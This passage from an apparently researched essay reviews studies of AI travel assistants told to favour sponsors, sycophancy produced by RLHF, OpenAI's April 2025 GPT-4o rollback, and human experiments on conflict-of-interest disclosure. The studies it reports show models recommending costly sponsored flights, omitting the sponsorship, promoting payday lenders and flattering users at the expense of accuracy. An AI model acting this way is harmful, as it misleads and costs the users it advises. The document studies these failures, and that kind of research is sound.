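Here *α* is the model's baseline tendency, and *β* and *γ* are the weights it gives to the customer's cost and the site's income. Most models responded to the customer's cost, but few responded consistently to the commission. Inderst and Ottaviani's human adviser becomes more biased as the commission grows, whereas for these models the request to favour a sponsor seems to matter much more than how much the sponsor pays.

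Assistants don't always take cost into account. When customers couldn't afford either flight, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on still recommended the sponsored one to 93% of poorer customers and all of the richer ones.

### A second team's attempt

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They worked from the published description, and their first attempt went wrong in three ways that produced no error message:

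- A second model, the "judge", classifies each reply. Their judge used up its length limit on reasoning before giving a verdict, so the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7% when it should have been around 65%.
- Some models returned their answers in an unexpected data field, so the software stored blank replies.
- The judge could read the tested model's private reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring" from the system prompt. It counted this as telling the user, and the rate of omitted sponsorship came out at 3%.

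These were faults in the reproduction, not in Wu's study, but they show how easily such a test can produce a reassuring number.

After the fixes, the ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten recommended the flight more often to richer customers. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by only a few points. The main pattern therefore holds for a largely different set of models.

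The individual figures agree less well. GPT-3.5 Turbo interrupted 11% of bookings, compared with 73% to 86% in Wu's results. Maier and colleagues emphasise a close match on that model's baseline tendency, 0.81 against Wu's 0.86, but the two numbers seem to be on different scales. The 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 69%. Wu's values look like probabilities, because Claude 4.5 Opus has a value of zero in a test where it apparently never chose the sponsor, and log-odds of zero would mean it chose the sponsor half the time. If so, the gap is about 17 percentage points.

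The measured rates also depend on the judge. For the same 1,000 replies, three judges put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. They disagreed even more about how often replies omitted the sponsorship. Two judges found this in about a third of replies, and the other in 5%. Wu's comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates, because a single judge assessed all the models.

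In the payday-loan test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The count relied on keywords, so it would also have included warnings against payday loans. Maier and colleagues estimate from 30 replies that this inflated the count by less than 2%, but that sample is too small to support the estimate. Even if none of the 30 replies had contained a warning, the true share of warnings could be nearly 10%.

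### Incentives and instructions

Later studies suggest that instructions to promote a product affect models much more than information that someone would profit from it. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested GPT-6 Sol, a much newer model than any Wu tested. The model asked a simulated shopper one question about their preferences, and then a separate recommender, which had no information about sponsors, chose between two products. Telling GPT-6 Sol that the platform would benefit from one product, but that it should stay helpful, changed none of 40 recommendations. Telling it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's raised the sponsored product's share of recommendations from 40% to 70%.

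*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports similar results. Models that weren't told to persuade described sponsored and other books the same way. Models told to persuade wrote about 67 more words on sponsored books, praised them lavishly and hedged about the alternatives, but rarely invented facts.

In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) had a small open-weight model write travel offers after being told to take commissions into account, while other models played the travellers. In one set of trials, the simulated travellers' acceptance rate was 7.7 percentage points higher with these offers than with a bare factual description. The trials covered only borderline decisions, and the comparison can't separate the effect of commissions from that of ordinary sales language.

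None of these later studies repeats the flight task on a newer GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Maier did test two Qwen models from 2026, which recommended the sponsored flight in 81% and 73% of trials. Li's null result is encouraging, but it comes from a task that involved asking a question rather than recommending a flight, and the mild instruction was weaker than Wu's.

### Whether the models did anything wrong

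The travel writer Gary Leff, in View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objects that the models just followed instructions, as a safe model should. He adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, that richer customers may prefer to pay for a better airline, and that the experiment is not evidence that any live assistant steers its users.

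He is right about live assistants. Liu likewise notes that no public measurement shows how much any particular travel assistant steers people. Wu's setup is closer to a travel site that builds its own assistant on someone else's model than to ChatGPT, where the chat model normally doesn't receive the ads.

Wu chose the sponsors at random, so they were no better than the other airlines on average. The evidence about price is weaker, because the paper reports no trials without the sponsor instruction. Assistants might have recommended the more expensive flight in some cases anyway, particularly to richer customers.

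These models are meant to follow operators' instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and Anthropic counts both operators and users among the parties Claude serves. OpenAI has promised to put users ahead of revenue, but that promise covers its own conduct, and a travel site using its model may have other priorities.

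However, obedience doesn't explain all the results. No prompt asked models to keep quiet about sponsorship. The payday-loan prompt allowed promotion only for the user's benefit, and Claude 4.5 Opus received the same prompt as the models that recommended the lenders. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interests, most recommended the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it in more than 90% of trials.

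### Why past accuracy is a poor guide

It makes little difference to the user whether the model malfunctioned or followed its instructions. A customer who checked the fares, times and stops in Wu's experiment would have found them correct, and could reasonably have judged the assistant competent. But that competence did not predict which flight it would recommend. An operator can also add a sponsor to the system prompt overnight, and the user's earlier experience would then be of an assistant with different instructions.

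A good record makes people easier to mislead, which increases the danger. Jones's participants were misled when an assistant that had been right four times argued for a wrong answer. Maier and colleagues found that asking for a neutral comparison table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations, but a user who trusts the assistant has little reason to ask for one.

Other people's experience may not help users judge an assistant either. If the appendix figures are right, Gemini 3 Pro would have given the sponsored recommendation to a warehouse worker 8% of the time and to a neurosurgeon 65% of the time. The worker could honestly have vouched for the assistant to the neurosurgeon.

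## When assistants are shaped to win users' approval

An assistant can give biased advice even when no sponsor is involved. Operators want users to like the answers and come back, and people often like to hear that they are right. This can encourage sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. If a traveller writes that the more expensive flight is surely the better deal, a sycophantic assistant will find reasons to agree, whichever airline sells it.

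Users are often right, and an assistant should agree with them when they are. But a sycophantic assistant also agrees with many users who are wrong, so its agreement carries little information. Suppose an assistant agrees with 95% of users who are right and 60% of users who are wrong. If a user has an even chance of being right, the assistant's agreement should raise that chance to only 61%, while its disagreement should lower it to 11%. If the assistant agreed with just 10% of users who are wrong, its agreement would raise the chance to 90%. A user with calibrated trust in a sycophantic assistant would therefore discount its agreement but still take its objections seriously.

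### How approval enters training

After a model has learned to produce text, companies adjust its behaviour using feedback. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers by how much people would prefer them.
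3. The company trains the assistant to write higher-scoring answers, while limiting how far it moves from the original model.
4. The company tries the new version on some users and watches their ratings and how much they use it. Those ratings can feed the next round of training.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how the third step can turn a small bias into a large one. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user's mistake gets one score and every answer that corrects it gets another. Then:

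$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta\,(\text{score for agreeing} - \text{score for correcting})}$$

Here *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the original model goes along with a mistake 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Under the standard model of such choices, training with a *β* of 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, which raises agreement to 39%. Agreement reaches 59% when *β* is 3 and 76% when *β* is 5, although raters still prefer the agreeing answer in only 60% of comparisons.

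The same pressure would reduce sycophancy if raters preferred corrections, so its effect depends largely on which answers score higher. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user pushed for a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement with the user on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

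Human raters seem to prefer agreement less strongly than this might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta researchers, examined three collections of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of that preference came from cases where the user was right.

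The averages hide large differences between datasets, however. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to capture diverse values, the margin was −2.3 points. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as happens with a thumbs-up button. The Chatbot Arena figure fits that conjecture, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

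Replacing the human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on criteria like these agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria rewarded the opposite values. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Values chosen at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

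### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of one such failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

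Before the release, OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions.

By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let such problems block a launch even when users' ratings are good.

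User feedback thus helped both to cause the problem and to expose it. A rating given right after an answer shows whether the user liked it, while more considered complaints came only once the model was in wide use. The flattery was also crude enough for people to notice. A milder form might have passed the same checks and remained in the model.

### What users reward

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, reported 8% more trust in its competence and 9% more in its integrity, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also more convinced that they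 had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

These preferences are hard to interpret. In a preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed the non-sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. People may well prefer approval to condemnation without preferring it to balanced advice. More tellingly, Cheng, Lee and colleagues also found that participants described both versions as objective or fair about equally often, so they did not seem to recognise the flattery as a bias.

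In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

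In another of their experiments, participants had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about questionable decisions, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Those with the sycophantic assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one, and they increasingly felt that it understood them. Nobody told them whether the advice was good, so this is another case of experience without feedback.

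Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied the drawbacks of withholding approval from users. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. Another had instructions to be mildly sycophantic, a third to be strongly sycophantic, and the ordinary version had no special instructions.

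On a separate set of factual questions, a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers. The objective version finished with 82% of its answers right, the ordinary one with 60%, the mildly sycophantic one with 45% and the strongly sycophantic one with 9%. Yet human participants trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5), and found it less respectful and less satisfying than any other version. Their ratings of the ordinary version did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic ones.

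That looks like badly miscalibrated trust, but the participants were discussing opinions and never saw any version abandon a correct fact. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so the objective version may have lost trust by sounding cold, much as warmth can raise reliance. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest preference for extra flattery.

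### Whether companies will supply it

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy, because users prefer it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested that reasoning more directly. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted an ordinary assistant or a more sycophantic one before deciding.

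The ordinary assistant was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But people rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, those models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary assistant, with no upward trend over time.

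Together with Naveed and Fain's results, this suggests that users' approval peaks at a moderate level of sycophancy. Companies therefore have some commercial reason not to go far below that level, but little reason to go far beyond it.

A moderate level of flattery may also do less harm than people fear. Participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after consulting the ordinary assistant than without it. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected them to move apart. The assistant also slightly improved accuracy on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users discount the flattery they are used to, and that only extra flattery misleads them. That is plausible for investment choices but less obviously true of quarrels with a friend, where Cheng's participants thought flattering answers were fair.

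Economic theory gives companies reasons both to tell users what they already believe and to be truthful. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), if users are sufficiently more likely to check answers that surprise them, a company does best when its model shifts some answers towards what users already believe, even if nobody enjoys flattery. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), competition can keep the better-informed system truthful, because a user who compares two systems and cannot tell which is better informed picks the more extreme answer. But voters in Chatbot Arena, who make this kind of comparison, leaned towards the more agreeable answer.

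Companies' assistants also differ widely in how sycophantic they are. On Bhattacharjee's test, 14 models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of Anthropic's Claude models among the lowest. A company can evidently keep sycophancy low and still sell its assistant. All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when a short profile of the user came before the question, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. An operator that adds user profiles to make its assistant more appealing may therefore make it more sycophantic without retraining it.

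Flattery harms companies too. It makes an assistant worse at work that depends on correct answers, and a bad enough case forces a public reversal like OpenAI's. Companies have published apologies and proposed remedies. The Meta researchers recommend rebalancing the human ratings used in training and leaving out user profiles when a question calls for factual correction. Outsiders can check the results by asking an assistant the same question with opposite opinions attached and comparing the answers, which makes flattery much easier to test for than a hidden commission.

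### By-product or design

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that human flatterers act deliberately, for their own gain, whereas an AI system's sycophancy emerges from its training data, objectives and design choices. This means the model isn't scheming, but the company operating it could still deliberately train it to flatter users because flattered users return more often.

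OpenAI describes its assistant's flattery as a side effect that it failed to measure while trying to make better use of feedback. This is the company's own account, but it includes the unflattering admission that OpenAI overrode its testers. The distinction between a side effect and a deliberate choice becomes less clear once a company knows what its ratings reward. If it sees that agreement brings more users back and leaves the training signal unchanged, it has made a choice, even if nobody wrote an instruction to flatter. In Baier's terms, a company that doesn't notice the side effect lets users down, while one that knowingly profits from it comes closer to betraying them.

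No label in general use covers the possibility that the pursuit of approval may have shaped an answer. A "sponsored" label would not apply, because nobody has paid to influence the answer. A warning about mistakes suggests that errors are random, but these errors tend to favour what the user already thinks. The affected answers would also be hard to single out for labelling, because the pressure comes from training and affects the whole assistant.

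In an experiment reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed some users of a sycophantic chatbot a banner with a general warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. People who saw the banner trusted the chatbot less, but after the conversation they were about as convinced that they were in the right as people who saw no banner.

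## What disclosure did for people advised by humans and shown advertisements

A label is supposed to let users correct for a bias they couldn't otherwise see. A traveller who learns that an airline pays the assistant's operator can take its praise of that airline less seriously. For the label to leave the traveller better off, five conditions have to hold:

1. The user notices the label.
2. The user understands that the advice itself may be bent.
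3. The user discounts the advice by about the right amount, and only where it is bent.
4. The user has a better option to act on.
5. The adviser does not respond to the label by pushing harder.

In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) say that disclosing conflicts of interest would probably work if people were perfectly rational and well informed. Recipients would discount advice from conflicted advisers, and advisers who expected this would avoid conflicts or give credible assurances about them. Experiments on human advisers and on advertisements show how far real people fall short of this ideal.

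### Noticing a label and grasping what it means

Marketing researchers often explain the effect of labels with Friestad and Wright's (1994) model of persuasion knowledge, which is what people believe about who tries to persuade them, why, and by what tactics. People combine it with what they know about the topic and the persuader. Once they recognise a remark as a tactic, they interpret it differently, so they no longer take a shop assistant's compliment on a jacket as an opinion about the jacket. They may still buy the jacket, because persuasion knowledge helps people cope with persuasion and does not always lead them to resist it. Sah (2023) explains in *The paradox of disclosure* that the model implies people trust a message less once they are aware of an ulterior motive.

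Readers often miss the label that should tell them they are looking at an advertisement. Native advertising is paid content made to look like the articles or posts around it. In *Going Native* (Wojdynski and Evans, 2016), only 17 of the 242 people shown a labelled native ad recognised it as advertising. More people recognised the ad when the label used the word "advertising" or "sponsored" instead of a vaguer phrase, and when the label was in the middle or at the bottom of the article instead of at the top. Lewandowski and colleagues (2018) found similar confusion about search ads. Only a small percentage of the 1,000 German internet users they tested could reliably tell ads from ordinary results in pictures of Google's result pages.

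Even fewer people see information that they have to look up. By US law, drug and device companies' payments to doctors must appear on a public website. But Sah cites a study in which only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor's entry on a site that publishes such payments.

A well-designed notice can make most patients aware of a physician's conflict of interest. In a randomised trial at Cleveland Clinic that Sah describes, the hospital mailed patients a letter before their appointment if their physician had a financial relationship of $20,000 or more with industry. The letter explained the risks and benefits of such relationships, and the researchers had checked that patients understood it. Afterwards, 57% of patients knew about their physician's conflict, but the letter had no significant effect on their trust in the physician or the hospital, or on missed and cancelled appointments.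 Only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of the physician.

The trial included just over 1,900 patients, enough to detect a small change in trust. It did not measure whether patients became more sceptical of particular recommendations, such as a drug made by the company that paid their doctor. Sah suggests that patients were motivated to keep trusting their physicians because it is hard to look for another doctor when you are ill.

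### Disclosure as a sign of expertise

Some people who notice a conflict of interest draw the wrong conclusion from it. A patient may think that a company pays a doctor because the doctor is a leading expert.

Surgeons who diagnose early prostate cancer sometimes tell patients that being surgeons biases them towards surgery. Sah and colleagues analysed more than 250 recorded consultations at four American veterans' hospitals. Six months later, 71% of patients whose surgeon had disclosed this bias had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the others, although the two groups' preferences had not differed significantly beforehand. Surgeons who disclosed their bias may have differed in other ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor play the surgeon. Disclosure raised the share choosing surgery from 65% to 74%, apparently because it increased trust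 in the surgeon's expertise. But the actor also said he knew more about surgery than radiation, so the men were responding to a claim of expertise as well as a disclosed bias.

The evidence from blogs does not have that problem. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) had young adults read a real blogger's post that explained how to make a small flat look bigger and praised an apartment-search website. Some versions added, in large bold type, that the website had sponsored the post and paid the blogger for the review. Readers of those versions trusted the blogger's expertise more and were more inclined to follow the advice and click on the sponsor's link.

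Fewer than half of the people who saw the disclosure could recall it, so it seems to have affected them without much conscious thought. When the researchers asked readers to write down their thoughts about the disclosure, the post became less persuasive, but it was often still at least as persuasive as a post with no disclosure. A label can therefore help the sponsor when people only partly notice it.

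### Jars of coins and Pittsburgh houses

The two best-known experiments on disclosure measured how much advisers inflated their advice and how much recipients discounted it. Cain ran them with George Loewenstein and Don Moore, and they published the first in 2005 and the second in 2011. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports both in detail.

In the first experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University played either advisers or estimators. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to an estimator.

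Estimators earned up to $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. Some advisers were paid on the same scale, so they had no conflict of interest. The others earned more the further the estimator's guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. For half of these conflicted advisers, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed how the adviser was paid.

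The second experiment replaced the jars with four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for $175,000 to about $200,000. Its 261 participants stayed in the same pairs for four rounds, so estimators could learn how far to trust their adviser. Estimators and advisers both saw a photograph and a description of each house, but only advisers saw its tax valuation and the prices of comparable homes. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict copied out by hand a statement that they earned more when the estimate was high.

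| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coins: gap between suggestion and estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Coins: recipient's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Coins: recipient's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Houses: adviser's suggestion | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: recipient's discount | $614 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
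| Houses: recipient's estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Houses: recipient's pay per round | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

In both experiments, disclosure led advisers to inflate their suggestions further, and recipients did not discount them enough to compensate. Recipients' average estimates rose in both, though the increases could be due to chance. Recipients also earned less, a difference that was statistically significant for the houses and just short of significance for the coins.

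The coin experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. People tended to underestimate the coins' value, so inflated advice often moved their estimates closer to the truth. With disclosure, their average estimate was $18.14, almost exactly the true average of $18.16. They did worse because their individual estimates were off by an average of $6.69, compared with $5.14 without disclosure.

The house experiment avoids this problem, and it suggests that the advisers contributed more to the harm than the recipients did. Recipients who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $14,400 more than those who did not. If the advice had stayed the same, this would have brought their estimates much closer to the true average price of about $190,000. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by about $19,300. Recipients may have discounted more partly because the suggestions were more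 extreme, so this calculation probably overstates how well disclosure would have worked if the advisers had not changed their advice in response.

Neither experiment showed that feedback reduced the harm from disclosure. Participants learned the true values in the last three coin rounds, and in the last two house rounds they learned what the previous house had sold for. Cain notes that more rounds might have taught recipients how far to discount the advice.

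Recipients also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it, which psychologists call anchoring. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no detectable difference. But each combination of suggestion and warning had only about 14 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the warnings.

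### Why advisers pushed harder

Cain and colleagues propose two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice to make up for how much they expect recipients to discount it. The other is moral licensing. Most advisers hold back somewhat because they feel bad about misleading people, but exaggerating may seem fair once the recipient has been warned.

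Loewenstein and colleagues point out that strategic exaggeration in response to disclosure makes little sense for a purely selfish adviser, who would already have been exaggerating as much as was profitable. Disclosure can therefore make advice worse only if something had kept the adviser from exaggerating that much before.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less because they expected recipients to dismiss advice that was too extreme. The evidence for moral licensing was clearer, since people judged giving deliberately misleading advice to be less unethical if a disclosure came first.

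Disclosure also backfired in a later experiment with a different task. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) gave advisers the exact number of filled dots in a large grid, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of it. Advisers who profited from overestimates suggested a number 29 dots too high on average when their conflict of interest was hidden, and 92 too high when it was disclosed. Recipients who saw the disclosure said they trusted the advice less, but their estimates were 100 dots too high on average, so as a group they did not discount the advice.

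### Trusting the advice less and following it more

People may distrust advice when the adviser discloses a conflict of interest, but follow it anyway to avoid offending or disappointing the adviser. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited members of the public to choose between two dice, each with its own list of prizes. Nearly everyone in a pilot test preferred die A. Each chooser got a recommendation from a stranger, who in most cases would win a prize only if the chooser picked die B. Choosers could see both lists, so they did not need the adviser's expertise.

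The table shows how often choosers took the worse die when their adviser recommended it.

| Situation | No disclosure | A third party discloses | The adviser discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing in front of the adviser | 53% | – | 81% |
| The same, with larger prizes | 36% | – | 82% |
| Adviser may not know of the disclosure | – | 52% | 84% |
| Adviser knows of the disclosure | – | 72% | 92% |
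| Adviser does not know of the disclosure | – | 47% | 92% |
| Choosing in front of the adviser, before reconsidering | 28% | – | 88% |
| The same people, after the adviser left | 28% | – | 50% |
| Choosing in private from the start | 15% | – | 59% |

In the first experiment, people who heard about the conflict from the adviser were less likely to think the adviser had put their interests first, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. The researchers call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure works like a request for a favour. They also describe insinuation anxiety, the worry that rejecting the advice would imply that the adviser was corrupt.

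The effect also appeared outside the laboratory. Sah describes an experiment on a ferry in which a man offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth slightly less on average for completing a survey. The ticket was the choice of 8% of passengers when he made no recommendation, 20% when he recommended it, and 42% when he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it.

The pressure depends on the setting. When the same researchers had people listen to a recording of a doctor and say what they would do, disclosure still made them more worried about seeming distrustful, but it either reduced their willingness to follow the advice or left it unchanged. This may be because people underestimate how awkward it would be to refuse a real doctor, or because patients feel little duty to increase a doctor's income.

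Disclosure by a third party reduced the pressure but did not clearly protect anyone. In the experiment where choosers could not be sure what the adviser knew, 52% took the worse die, while 53% did so without disclosure in the first experiment. The prizes differed slightly, so the comparison is rough.

### Having somewhere else to turn

*Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010), a legal study, repeated the recipients' half of the coin experiment online, using photographs of jars and the average suggestions from the original. Participants who guessed without advice were wrong by $11.65 on average. Those who received inflated advice with a disclosure came within $6.49 of the value that unconflicted advisers had put on the jars. The two errors are measured against different values, but the difference suggests that most people would have done worse by ignoring the advice than by following it.

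Robertson concludes that disclosure should help most when the adviser knows little more than the client and is strongly biased. His example is the retail stockbroker, since few professionals can pick winning stocks. When the adviser knows far more, as a surgeon does, a client who rejects biased advice is left with their own guess, which is even worse. Disclosure can also do harm when an adviser with a conflict of interest gives good advice anyway, because clients may reject it.

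A second, unbiased adviser can solve this problem, and Robertson found that disclosure improved people's estimates when one was available. But people were poor judges of when they needed one. In Cain and colleagues' final study, people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, with or without disclosure, but gave it less weight when they also had unbiased advice. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, the unbiased advice had this effect only when recipients knew which advice was biased and which was not, the bias was obvious, and both pieces of advice arrived at the same time.

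### When disclosure helped

Disclosure helped most clearly when advisers could refuse a conflict of interest. In a second dot experiment, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose between earning $5 if the recipient's estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. When recipients would not learn of the choice, 63% of advisers chose the conflicted $10 option, compared with 33% when recipients would learn of it. With disclosure, average advice improved from 62 dots too high to 8, and the share of recipients who got the number right rose from 14% to 35%.

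Most of the advisers who refused the conflict of interest gave ethical reasons. They also earned less than those who accepted it, so they were not just choosing the more profitable option. In a third experiment, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict without disclosure, 16% with mandatory disclosure, and 23% with voluntary disclosure. In the voluntary condition, the researchers told recipients whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose, which made silence look suspicious.

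Disclosure also seems to help when professional standards put the client first. Sah reports experiments in which disclosure reminded working advisers of their profession's norms. Advice improved where those norms favoured clients and got worse where they favoured profit.

In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect or recipients could punish them. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many suggested numbers outside it. Feedback then showed that they had lied, so a conflict disclosed in the next round looked especially damning. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a recipient who chose to start sanctions could be certain that an adviser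 who had lied would be punished.

Real advisers can usually claim they believed their advice, and often they did. Cain and Banker give the example of doctors with ties to opioid makers, and say many of these doctors probably thought the drugs were right for their patients. They make a similar criticism of some of Sah's experiments, in which the medical advisers knew they were recommending the worse option but the financial advisers had room for doubt.

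Cain is defending his own earlier findings here, but his objection is strong, and an independent experiment supports it. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used jars of coins because advisers could always claim to have guessed honestly. Advisers earned 75 cents each time a client chose them and another 50 cents if the client then picked a particular jar. Clients rated them from one to five stars, and later clients saw the average. Without disclosure, advisers showed no systematic bias towards the jar that earned them the extra 50 cents. When clients knew about the extra payment, the advice became biased, and clients did not fully correct for it.

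Reputation therefore worked in both kinds of experiment, but disclosure strengthened it only where clients could catch a lie. Where they could not, disclosure seems to have made self-serving advice more acceptable. Deck and Tracy's experiment had only 72 participants, so the group without disclosure may have had a bias that went undetected.

### What may carry over to an AI assistant

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, so extending their results to one requires inference. The effects that occur in the recipient's mind seem the most likely to carry over. A user absorbed in a long answer can miss a label as easily as someone reading an article. An inflated estimate of what a good hotel costs may stick whether it came from a person or a program. And a user who reads that an airline is the assistant's "partner" may assume that the assistant knows more about that airline, just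 as readers of the sponsored blog post trusted the blogger's expertise.

Users will often lack a better option too. They ask an assistant because it knows more than they do, and Robertson expects disclosure to do the most harm in that situation.

Moral licensing should not affect a model directly, because a model probably feels no guilt that a label could relieve. But it might affect the people who run the model. A product team that would hesitate to steer users secretly may feel free to steer them once every sponsored recommendation has a label.

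An operator could also produce something like strategic exaggeration without intending to. Suppose a label reduces the share of users who book the sponsor's flight from 30% to 24%. If the operator then tests several versions of the assistant and keeps the one that brings in the most bookings, that version may use more persuasive wording that cancels out the label's effect. An operator can compare versions across millions of conversations, whereas the advisers in the house experiment had four rounds to adjust.

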